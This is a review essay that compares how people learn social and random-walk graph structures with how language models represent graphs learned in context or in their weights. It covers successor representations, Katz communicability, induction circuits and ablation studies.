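Aslarus, Son and colleagues (2025) followed a network of first-year students at Brown University as it formed (*Early insight into social network structure predicts climbing the social ladder*). Up to 187 students reported their friendships at six points in the year, and the researchers counted a friendship only if both people reported it. In the autumn, 100 of them also judged which of the other students were friends with each other.

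For each student, Aslarus and colleagues estimated how strongly these judgements depended on whether a pair really were friends and whether they belonged to the same community. Students whose judgements followed the communities more closely in the autumn gained more eigenvector centrality by the spring. The estimate was 0.08 on a centrality scale of 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.13), after controlling for extroversion and number of friends.

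Knowledge of specific friendships had an estimated effect of 0.05, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.12. This interval overlaps heavily with the one for knowledge of communities, so we can't conclude that knowing the communities matters more. Once the network had settled in the spring, students with better knowledge of specific friendships were more central at that time.

Students' knowledge in autumn came before their rise in centrality, which is better evidence than a single survey could give. But the centrality measure, as described earlier, concentrates on the densest group. By spring, different students held 90% of the 20 most central positions, while the students with the most friends were mostly the same. That could happen if a different group became the densest. Its members would all gain centrality, and being in a tightly knit group might also make it easier to see who belongs to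 which group. Aslarus and colleagues themselves suggest that a central dormitory room or shared classes could improve both a student's knowledge and their chances of making friends.

People use a map of their network more directly when they gossip. Xia, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge of information cascades through social networks facilitates strategic gossip*, studied how people spread information widely without its subject finding out. According to the preprint's abstract, the first three experiments used artificial networks and 568 participants. People preferred to tell someone who was popular but distant from the subject of the gossip (Brown University, 2025). A person could do this with a rough impression of who is popular and who is close to the subject. The choices show that people use distance in the network, but several kinds of distance could explain them.

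### Shortest paths or sums over walks?

The Brown network also provides the most direct test of which distance people use. In *Hippocampal Encoding of Abstract Cognitive Maps Supports Navigation*, Teoh, Son and colleagues (2024) analysed the same 100 students' judgements of who was friends with whom. The students were right 84% of the time, but few pairs are friends, so answering no every time would also score well. Their average *d*′, which corrects for this, was 0.99, compared with zero for guessing. The pairs they wrongly called friends were usually close in the network.

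Teoh and colleagues compared the successor representation with Katz communicability, which for two different people is

$$K = \alpha A + \alpha^2 A^2 + \alpha^3 A^3 + \dots$$

Katz communicability resembles the communicability that Garvert and colleagues used, but each extra step reduces a walk's weight by the same factor, α. If everyone has *k* friends and α = γ/*k*, Katz communicability and the successor representation are identical for any two people. A community graph in which every node has the same number of links therefore can't distinguish them. In the Brown network, students had between 1 and 28 friends, so the two measures made different predictions.

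Katz communicability fitted better than the successor representation for most students, with a clear advantage in 93 of 100. But the question the students answered may have favoured it. The successor representation divides each person's links by their number of friends, so the probability of stepping from someone with 28 friends to any one of them is only 0.036, compared with 0.5 for someone with two friends. That makes sense for predicting whom a person will be with next, but whether two people are friends doesn't depend on how many other friends they have. Katz communicability could therefore have fitted better even if students looked only one step ahead.

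In the scanner, 43 students looked at photographs of 22 others. Katz communicability predicted which people evoked similar patterns in the anterior hippocampus (*p* = 0.030), but the successor representation did not (*p* = 0.31). *Medial temporal lobe encodes cognitive maps of real-world social networks*, a later preprint on a Brown network of the same size, places the map of long-range connections in the entorhinal cortex instead. It also reports that people with a stronger map there were better at brokering connections within their communities.

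The version published in *PNAS* added shortest-path distance to the comparison. According to Engstrom's summary in *How Does the Brain Create Social Network Maps?*, Katz communicability explained people's judgements better than the three other models, including the one based on shortest paths. Patterns in the right entorhinal cortex followed the multi-step map, while the right anterior hippocampus may represent direct ties.

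This is good evidence that people's beliefs about a real network combine many routes instead of using only the shortest one. The brain evidence is weaker because the main region changed between the conference paper and the later versions, and because a match with Katz communicability in one region doesn't by itself show that shortest paths fit worse there.

Nor does the match show that the map is spectral in the sense that matters here. If $u_k$ are the eigenvectors of *A* and $\lambda_k$ their eigenvalues, then

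$$K_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\alpha\lambda_k}{1-\alpha\lambda_k}\,u_{k,i}\,u_{k,j}$$

When α is close to its upper limit of 1/λ₁, the first term dominates, and $K_{ij}$ is roughly proportional to the product of the two people's eigenvector centralities. A good fit could then come mostly from how central each person is, rather than from which people are close to each other in the network. Researchers could check this by removing the first term and testing whether the next few eigenvectors still predict the patterns.

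Physical distance could also confound the results for this network, because the students lived in three dormitories and people often befriend their neighbours. The hippocampus and entorhinal cortex represent places, so a map of where everyone lives could look like a map of who knows whom. Adding the distance between rooms to the analysis would help separate the two. A better test would be to scan the same students in the autumn and again in the spring, and see whether two people's patterns become more alike when they become friends without either of them moving.

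## Language models given the same random walks

A language model can take the participant's place in these experiments. It reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its weights don't change while it reads, so it can learn a new graph only from the text it is given. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers. This is a different team from the one that studied entrepreneurs. They placed 16 everyday words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid and linked each word to those directly beside, above and below it. Unlike the lattice in the key-press experiments, this grid doesn't wrap around, so corner words have two links and inner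 words have four. The model read the list of words visited by a random walk on the grid. The researchers also tried a hexagonal lattice and a ring. For the ring, the text consisted of random linked pairs instead of a continuous walk.

The model's score is the total probability it gives to the words that the graph allows next. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.19. After about 1,000 words, Llama scores roughly 0.90.

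They also looked at the model's activations, the list of numbers that each layer holds for every position in the text. For each word, they averaged the activations from its appearances among the last 50 words, then plotted the first two principal components of these averages. As the walk got longer, the plot came to look like the grid. On the ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as expected from their meanings, but on opposite sides by layer 26. Four other models, two Llama and two Google Gemma 2, gave similar results.

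Since a flat plot can mislead, Park and colleagues also measured Dirichlet energy:

$$E(H) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word *i*, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words *i* and *j* share a link and 0 otherwise. The energy extends the standard measure of how abruptly a pattern changes from single numbers to lists of numbers. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. But the order alone doesn't establish this, because separate processes for learning the structure and for predicting would produce the same order if the first needed less text.

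They also argue that the model isn't just copying. They compared Llama with two hypothetical copiers, one that predicts perfectly after a word has appeared once and one that needs two appearances. Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, which matched neither copier. But a copier that needs many repetitions wouldn't match them either, so the comparison rules out only copying that works after one or two appearances.

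### A week in the wrong order

The days of the week are a harder case, because models already represent them in a ring that follows the calendar. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days into a new ring and gave Llama pairs of neighboring days from that ring. The model began by predicting the usual order, soon stopped, and gradually switched to the new order.

The model's activations changed less than its predictions. In layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the days in their ordinary weekly order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The energy for the new graph also fell in those two components. A model can therefore predict well from a graph that has only a secondary effect on the distances between its representations.

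### Why low energy gives a spectral layout

Park and colleagues suggest that the model carries out something like energy minimisation as it reads. They prove that, under certain conditions, the lowest-energy arrangement is the spectral layout. The proof splits the activations into separate directions. Along direction *k*, the words are spread by an amount $\sigma_k$ and follow a pattern $u_k$ over the graph, so the energy is

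$$E(H) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\,E(u_k)$$

The energy would be zero if every word had the same activation. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a minimum spread in each of several directions, with a different minimum for each. The lowest-energy arrangement has only the minimum spread in each direction, with the largest spread going to the slowest pattern, the next largest to the second slowest, and so on. The slowest pattern is constant, and principal component analysis removes it by subtracting the mean, so the first two components are the next two slowest patterns.

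Llama's components came close to this prediction. Their cosine similarity with the slow patterns, where 1 is a perfect match, was about 0.95 on the grid, 0.94 on the ring and 0.75 on the hexagonal lattice. This is good evidence that the main visible layout is spectral. But we can't tell from these similarities how much of the distance between words lies in those two components, or whether the model minimises anything.

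Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer an explanation that doesn't need minimisation. It relies on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. They assume that each position draws on four sources: earlier appearances of the same word, appearances of its neighbours, all the earlier words, and the first token. The last two contribute much the same thing to every word, so they have little effect on distances. If the word itself has weight *a* and its neighbours have weight *b*, each layer multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ by

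$$a + b\lambda$$

Slow patterns have the largest λ, so they dominate after many layers, as they do in sums over walks. The word's own contribution matters because the fastest pattern on a square grid, which alternates like a chessboard, has λ = −1. Averaging the neighbours alone would flip this pattern's sign at every layer without shrinking it.

Yang and colleagues prove that the fast patterns vanish relative to the slow ones as first the length of the text and then the number of layers grow without limit. The proof allows for nonlinear steps between the attention layers, as long as these don't amplify the fast patterns too much. It also explains why, in the original results, words at the edge of the grid bunch together and the energy never reaches zero. The words bunch together because attention gives more weight to words that appear more often, which distorts the graph the model effectively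 uses. The energy stays above zero because the slow patterns persist, and even grow from layer to layer.

The proof assumes the attention weights and does not explain how they arise. The four sources account for more than 70% of the attention connections in the real model, so the assumption is reasonable, but it omits many of the connections. The proof also describes the limit of infinitely many layers, and does not establish how close a model with 32 layers comes to that limit.

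Yang and colleagues made 1% of the steps jump to a random word. With enough text, the model stopped predicting illegal steps. They take this as support for a bias towards slow patterns, but a model that only counted transitions would also favour legal steps, because they are far more common.

### Copying without a map

Arditi (2026), in the ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, replied that the model doesn't need the layout to predict the next word. An induction circuit, a mechanism that researchers already knew from other tasks, would be enough. Suppose the text contains "apple bird" and, much later, "apple" again:

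1. At "bird", a previous-token head looks one position back and adds information about "apple" to the activation for "bird".
2. At the second "apple", an induction head looks for earlier positions that carry information about a preceding "apple". It finds "bird" and makes that word more likely as the next prediction.

Every pair of consecutive words in the walk is a legal step, so every successor the circuit retrieves is legal. The grid allows 48 ordered transitions, and a walk of 1,400 words contains each about 29 times. The circuit can therefore predict well without representing anything beyond pairs, like the learner who only counts transitions.

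Arditi tested this by ranking all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they behaved like induction heads or previous-token heads on repeated random sequences, then setting the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero. Removing the top 32 induction heads this way cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and removing the top 32 previous-token heads cut it to 0.30. Removing 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 0.85.

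Removing the induction heads left the grid visible in the layout, but removing the previous-token heads did not. So the model can have a recognisable map and still predict badly, which is strong evidence against the idea that the map alone produces the predictions. But this doesn't show that induction heads add nothing to the map. They depend on previous-token heads, so removing the previous-token heads probably disables both.

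*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found that models with copied or reused layers rely more on induction heads than standard models do, so Arditi's exact figures may not hold for other models.

### A grid from one round of averaging

Arditi also explains where the layout comes from. A previous-token head mixes some of the last word's activation into the current one, and on a random walk the last word is always a neighbour. Averaging over many appearances of a word therefore gives roughly the word's own vector plus the mean of its neighbours' vectors:

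$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of words linked to word *i*. Arditi started with 16 random vectors, which showed no structure when plotted. After one round of this averaging, a plot of their first two principal components showed a clear grid.

We can see why by writing the vectors as the rows of a matrix *E*. Since multiplying by the transition matrix *T* averages the neighbours, the new matrix is $(I+T)E$. If *v* is an eigenvector of *T* with eigenvalue λ, then

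$$(I+T)v = v + \lambda v = (1+\lambda)v$$

One round therefore scales each pattern by 1 + λ. On the four-by-four grid, this gives:

| Patterns | λ | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (1) | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Slowest two | 0.78 | 1.78 | 18 |
| Next (1) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 7.6 |
| Next (2) | 0.33 | 1.33 | 4.2 |
| Middle (4) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faster (5) | −0.33 to −0.78 | 0.67 to 0.22 | 0.13 or less |
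| Chessboard (1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Random vectors contain all the patterns in roughly equal amounts, so before averaging, any two of the 15 non-constant patterns account for about 13% of the squared distance between words. After one round, the first two principal components account for about 37%, which is enough for them to stand out in a plot even though the other components still account for most of the distance. Five rounds would raise their share to about 87%. The averaging rule is one layer of the process Yang and colleagues describe, with equal weights for the word and its neighbours, so the two explanations are more similar than they first appear.

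We can conclude little from the original measurements, because a well-aligned plot and low energy are what we should expect if each word simply picks up traces of its predecessors. In the same calculation, the components match the slow patterns with a cosine of about 0.99 after only one round, if we rotate the axes to line up. The energy, as a share of the squared distance between all pairs of words, falls from 0.20 to about 0.11. To show that the slow patterns dominate Llama's map, researchers would have to report how much of the total distance those patterns account for.

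Individual activations support Arditi's account. When "math" followed "plane" or "egg", its activation tended to lie between the average position of "math" and that of the preceding word.

But Arditi acknowledges that the simple model leaves out a lot. A real head transforms the previous word's activation before adding it, and can carry over only part of it. The simple model also doesn't easily explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since previous-token heads work from the start of the text. The plots average over a window of fixed length, so the grid can't be getting clearer because the average includes more examples. Something about the mixing must change as the language model reads.

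### Does the layout help at all?

Even if the layout is a side effect of one process, it could still affect the predictions. Park and colleagues had tested whether it does by changing a word's first two components to match those of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% when they changed nothing. Changing three components raised the rate to 68%.

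*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) removed the layout instead. Deleting the three dimensions that held most of it reduced accuracy from 89% to 70%, while deleting three random dimensions made no difference. Removing 32 copying attention heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and deleting the layout as well reduced it to 20%, barely above chance.

These results make it hard to call the layout a pure by-product, but they don't show that the model reads positions from a map. The components that arrange the words in a grid also help to tell them apart, and an induction head relies on information about which word it is looking up. Making the representation of "apple" resemble that of "sand" might simply make the circuit retrieve what followed "sand". A better test would change the positions while preserving the information about which word is which.

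In *Belief or Circuitry*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish copying from knowledge of a graph by giving Llama-3.1-8B walks on two competing graphs. The text switched between a 16-word grid and a 16-word ring in blocks of 100 tokens. When both graphs used the same words and each supplied half the text, both layouts appeared in the activations, in separate sets of principal components.

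The result is compatible with neighbour averaging, although the researchers argue that copying would have produced one blended layout. A blend can contain two layouts, and principal components are always at right angles to one another. If the ring's order is largely unrelated to the grid's, averaging neighbours from both would amplify the slow patterns of both, and these could appear in different components.

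They also ran two experiments on the activations themselves. In the first, they took pairs of texts, one from each graph, that ended in the same word, and replaced the final activation from the ring text with the one from the grid text. This moved the model's preference 60% of the way towards the grid at layer 16 and 99% at layer 30. By layer 30, the model has nearly finished computing its prediction, so the replacement largely copies over the answer.

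Replacing the activation also shifted the model's predictions toward grid links that had never appeared in the ring text, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues take as evidence against pure copying. But those links could have appeared many times in the grid text that supplied the activation, and an induction circuit could have copied them there before the researchers transferred the activation.

The second experiment is more persuasive. The researchers calculated the average difference between activations from grid and ring texts, and added it to the activations for new ring texts. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid, while random changes of the same size moved it by about 2%. A single direction can therefore push predictions towards one graph. The change worked much less well for specific links that the text hadn't shown. If each word had the same place on the grid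 in every text, part of the effect could come from the model favouring words in the middle, which grid walks visit most.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies transitions and represents the larger structure. That is plausible, but some of their other evidence is weak. They found that the model needed more text to learn the grid than the ring and attribute this to a preference for simpler graphs. However, the grid has 48 ordered transitions and the ring has 32, so each grid transition appears less often in a text of the same length, and copying alone could also explain the difference. Their energy measure rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the text grew longer, but it should have fallen if the layout was improving.

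Withholding some word pairs from the text is a stricter test of whether a model is only copying pairs it has seen. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-27B walks on a hidden four-by-four grid. Each node stood for four words with similar meanings, and the text showed one of the four at random at each visit. The researchers kept certain pairs of words from ever appearing together, even though their nodes were linked. After a long text, the model still predicted these pairs more strongly than pairs from unlinked nodes, though less strongly than pairs it had seen.

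A circuit that recalls exact pairs couldn't do this. One that also matches similar words might, because the four words at each node were related. If "rain" has often led to an animal, the model may predict an animal after "snow" because "snow" is similar to "rain". Hosseini and colleagues also found that the path through the activations became straighter as predictions improved, but they didn't change the path to see whether the predictions would change. Repeating the experiment with unrelated words at each node would show whether the model can generalise from the graph alone.

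### Using the graph for another task

Predicting the next word of a walk doesn't require much knowledge of the graph. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use what they have encoded for a task other than predicting the next word. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo-2-13B on square grids and straight lines.

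The first change was only to where the walk appeared. In one condition, it was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The models did well in the first condition but poorly in the second, although their activations reflected the graph about equally well in both.

We would expect this if they depended on induction circuits. In the first condition, the last word of the walk comes right before the prediction, so the circuit can look it up directly. In the second, formatting tokens separate the two, so the model must first retrieve the last word.

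Lepori and colleagues then followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. The open models scored only about 40% on the four-by-four grid. For a rule of one step, a model could score about 33% by choosing any word that had appeared next to the new word in the walk. When the researchers listed every word's coordinates, some models scored over 75%, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty.

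The layout was also weaker in the activations for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely "inert", meaning that researchers can detect them but the model doesn't use them for the task. Because this claim is about particular tasks, it doesn't contradict Ransome's finding that removing the layout harms next-word prediction.

Four models that write out their reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, did better on lines but still failed on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. All four models date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

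A newer result suggests that the difficulty depends partly on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 worked examples before the final question. Each example contained its own walk, with the words in new positions, followed by correct answers for a two-step rule. The examples improved accuracy for nine models from seven families, including Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. They helped even when they used a graph of a different shape.

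The map was about as clear with worked examples as without them. A simple decoder could tell which words were linked about equally well in both cases, and the energy barely changed. But the examples did change where in the activations the decoder found the graph and how much the model used it. When Matsutani and colleagues removed the dimensions that held the graph, the probability of the correct answer fell further with worked examples than without them, relative to removing random dimensions.

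This is better evidence that a model can use a learned layout than its success at predicting the next word, since no two-step answer ever appears as a transition in the walk. But the researchers note that shortcuts, such as eliminating unlikely answers, also contributed to the improvement, so use of the layout explains only part of it. They traced the graph's role only in fairly small open models, so we don't know whether larger ones solve the task the same way.

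## People and language models compared

A language model keeps nothing of a graph from its prompt once the prompt ends, but Garvert and colleagues could still detect a graph in people's brain scans a day after those people were trained on it. A fair comparison therefore also has to include graphs that a model has learned in training and stored in its weights.

### Graphs in the weights

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to memorise a star-shaped graph, in which branches of equal length start at one central node and never meet. In some training examples, the model had to name a neighbour of a given node. In others, it had to name the first node of a branch when given the last. The researchers left a quarter of the branches out of this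 second kind of example. On those branches, the models chose the right first node with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs as large as 50,000 nodes.

The nodes of a branch had acquired similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, so the model could choose whichever neighbour of the centre was most similar to the last node. With only a table of neighbours, it would have had to trace each branch back one node at a time, and the longer examples never showed it the steps in between. The similarity appeared even when the researchers trained only on single links, so the longer examples can't have produced it.

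Similar models fail at the same task when the graph is given in the prompt as a list of links, even if the graph is tiny. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point to a parallel result in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), where models learned a ranking of seven objects from pairs close together in the ranking. The models could compare objects further apart if the ranking was in their weights, but struggled if it was in the prompt. How a model uses a prompt also depends on its earlier training. Models in the same paper developed induction heads if they had first been trained on copying, but not if they had first been trained on linear regression.

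Weights can also store a graph inaccurately. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on routes through directed graphs. Late in training, the models began to skip nodes, treating a node several steps away as a neighbour. Early in training, models given a list of allowed links in the prompt often used other links from the memorised graph.

| | People | Model, graph in the prompt | Model, graph in the weights |
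|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | About 1,600 pictures or 1,500 key presses | About 1,400 words | Every link, over many training steps |
| Persistence | At least a day | Until the prompt ends | Until further training |
| Existing meanings | Remain, in a partly separate map | Can keep the largest components | None, if training starts from scratch |
| Distortion | Crossings between communities seem too unlikely | Words at the edge of a grid bunch together | False links to nodes several steps away |
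| Unseen transitions | Slower responses to longer jumps | Some probability for withheld pairs of related words | Not tested in the same way |
| New task | Guesses about rewards, habitats and missing links | Often poor, even with examples of the rule | Finds the start of untrained branches |

### Which is the closer counterpart?

The amount of exposure people get in these experiments is closer to what a model gets from a prompt than from training. Each item appeared about 133 times on average in Garvert's experiment, 100 times in the key-press task and 88 times in a 1,400-word prompt. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, could generate nearly four million training examples from a graph of only ten nodes.

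People's knowledge of a graph persists and helps them answer new questions, which suggests that their learning is more like a change to a model's weights than learning in context. People may also carry structure from one graph to another. In the four-day experiment with lattices and community graphs, patterns of brain activity from one lattice partly carried over to another. Ransome found nothing like this in Llama's activations. When the same 16 words moved to new positions on the grid, the map appeared in an almost unrelated set of dimensions.

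The time course fits neither very well. On a tiny star graph, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a table of neighbours could form in two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. Dai's false links also came late. In people, the slowdown at crossings seems to be about as large early in a session as later, although recency could explain the early slowdown.

A model's weights seem to be the better comparison for what people still know the next day, and its prompt may be closer for reaction times during the session. An ordinary pretrained model would match people better than either if it trained briefly on one walk and then answered questions without the walk in its prompt. It would already have learned what its words mean, train on each word about 100 times, and have to store the graph in its weights. None of these studies trained a model this way.

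### Maps from word counts

Ordinary text also leaves graph-shaped patterns in a model's weights. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with simple word embeddings, which depend only on how often words appear near each other. The association between two words is roughly

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* in the same stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The main components of the embeddings are the strongest patterns in the table of these associations.

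The association between two months depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, and it falls roughly exponentially with that distance. The strongest patterns are therefore waves around the calendar, and the first two components place the months in a circle. Karkada and colleagues found similar circles in large language models.

This is closer to the human models than it looks, because an exponential that wraps around a ring has exactly the form of the successor representation for a random walk on that ring. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports strengths of 2.17 and 1.59 for the two components of the yearly circle in 17 million words of Wikipedia, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the twice-yearly components. A successor representation with γ of about 0.87 would give the same ratio of yearly to twice-yearly strength. If the remaining components follow the same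 formula, then even when the circle looks clean in a plot, it accounts for only about half of the squared distance between months.

Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence between two months from the table, and the circle still came out in the right order. Other words had supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" appears with December more than with August, and "beach" appears more with August. They could not rebuild the circle from number words, which have no season. This text was not produced by a walk around the calendar, whereas people in the picture experiments have only the sequence to learn from. A circle of months in a language model therefore isn't evidence that it learned a graph the way they do.

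### The argument from precedent

Park and colleagues say the human experiments gave "very similar results" to theirs, and Karkada and colleagues suggest that their mathematics may bear on grid cells. We can argue from these comparisons that we should expect to find graph-shaped features in trained networks, as we do in brains. Brains and language models both predict sequences, and prediction that blurs over several steps favours the patterns that vary most slowly across a graph.

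Language models learn by predicting the next token, but it is less certain that people do. People's reaction times suggest that they form expectations. However, the suppression that Garvert and colleagues measured didn't depend on the direction in which people had more often seen each pair, and a fading memory trace can link items without any prediction. The co-occurrence counts behind word embeddings also ignore order. A safer claim is that all these systems learn which items occur near each other. When a walk crosses every link equally often in both directions, learning this produces much the same map as learning to predict the next item.

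The second premise is mathematically sound for graphs where every node has the same number of links. Word counts also contain the blur by design, without any memory errors. The Wikipedia analysis counted pairs of words up to 16 places apart, with weights falling from 16 for adjacent words to 1 for words 16 places apart. On a random walk, this weighting averages over walks with a mean length of six steps. On the 15-node community graph, the two slow patterns would then account for over 98% of the squared distance between rows of the table.

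However, a network can favour slow patterns without blur. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a two-layer network on single links. The network had more dimensions than the graph had nodes, but it still kept only a few slow patterns. They can't fully explain why. Their transformers produced a rougher version of the same layout, which they suspect is a mixture of a map and a table of neighbours.

Slow patterns don't always dominate, either. In some deeper networks, and in those with separate embeddings for inputs and outputs, neighbours were far apart and nodes two steps apart were close together. This zigzag is one of the fastest patterns on the graph. Slow patterns alone make every node most similar to itself, so the network would predict that each item repeats, which never happens in the data. Fast patterns correct this error. The memory-error model has no such correction, and at β = 0.3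 on the community graph it gives an immediate repeat an average probability of 12%.

The argument's conclusion is true of at least some networks, but the human results add little support for it. Arditi showed that one round of averaging neighbours turns random vectors into a grid. Counting nearby words, compressing a transition table through a few hidden units, and training on single links can also give similar layouts, so finding such a layout in both brains and networks is very weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

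A mistake that people and language models share would be more informative. The false links in Dai's models may be one, since people also seem to find short jumps less surprising than long ones, but the resemblance may be superficial. Dai's models had practised whole routes towards a goal, and the researchers attribute the false links to heavy repetition of the most common routes. People in the key-press task had no goal to reach and saw no route more often than chance would produce.

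### Readable or used?

Lepori and colleagues distinguish between a map that researchers can read and one that a model uses. The same distinction applies to the brain. By this standard, the map in Garvert's scans was only readable. While people looked for grey patches on the objects, their response times didn't depend on the graph distance from the previous object (*p* = 0.49), which is unsurprising because the graph didn't help them find patches. Reaction times did follow communicability in a separate group that wasn't scanned. This shows that people's knowledge of the graph affects behaviour, but doesn't connect that effect to the entorhinal signal.

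Other experiments show that people use such knowledge to guess which objects share a habitat, infer links they haven't seen, and estimate the rewards of monsters they haven't tried. In some, people with a clearer map in a particular brain region also relied on that map more. This is better evidence than a map alone, but attention or motivation could improve both the map and the choices.

None of the imaging experiments disrupted the learned map and then tested whether people could still use it. The closest evidence comes from patients with amnesia, who do poorly on sequences built from pairs and triplets. But hippocampal damage affects far more than one map, and those sequences weren't walks on a graph.

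This experiment is easy to do in a language model. Ransome deleted the dimensions that held most of the grid, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues pushed predictions from one graph towards another by adding a single direction. Both interventions changed the output, though the first may also have damaged information about which word was which. So we have better causal evidence for Llama's map than for the human one, even though people do much more with what they learn.

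Describing the graph is another way to use it. Lepori and colleagues asked two Gemini 2.5 models what structure lay behind a walk, and the answers often mentioned a grid of the right size. The marking was lenient: an answer could count as correct even if it put every word in the wrong place. Garvert's participants reported no structure, while most people in the four-day experiment could describe the communities. We can infer little from a good description, or from the lack of one, about whether a map guides other behaviour.

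### One experiment for both

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) is the study closest to the human experiments. Llama processed walks on a graph with three communities of five everyday objects each. The paper concludes that Llama represents the objects much as the successor representation does, and learns this representation through step-by-step updates of the kind used in reinforcement learning.

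One of its tests was centred kernel alignment, which is related to representational similarity analysis and gives 1 for a perfect match. On the standard 15-node graph, this measure barely separates the candidates. With γ = 0.74, the successor representation scores 0.95 against the plain transition matrix and 0.97 against random vectors that have been through one round of neighbour averaging. How the match changes as the walk gets longer could be more informative than a high final score.

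The ring experiment by Lynn and colleagues would be a better test for comparing people and models, because it measures responses to transitions that never occurred in training. Both could learn the same 15-node ring, and researchers could read a model's response to any jump from its probabilities, without interrupting the walk.

At β = 0.3, the memory-error model gives these probabilities:

| Jump around the ring | Graph distance | Learned probability |
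|---|---|---|
| Three places | 2 | 0.065 |
| Four places | 2 | 0.045 |
| Five places | 3 | 0.026 |

A circuit that only copies pairs would respond the same way to all three jumps, while a map of graph distance would separate only the third from the others. Researchers could also run a model on enough walks to match the jumps precisely for recency.

Researchers should test a language model with the walk in its prompt, and again after brief training on the walk, with the walk removed from the prompt. People could take the same test during the session and the next day. If the model's probabilities fell with distance in the graph only after training, that would be a good reason to stop treating what a model picks up from its prompt as the counterpart of what people remember overnight.
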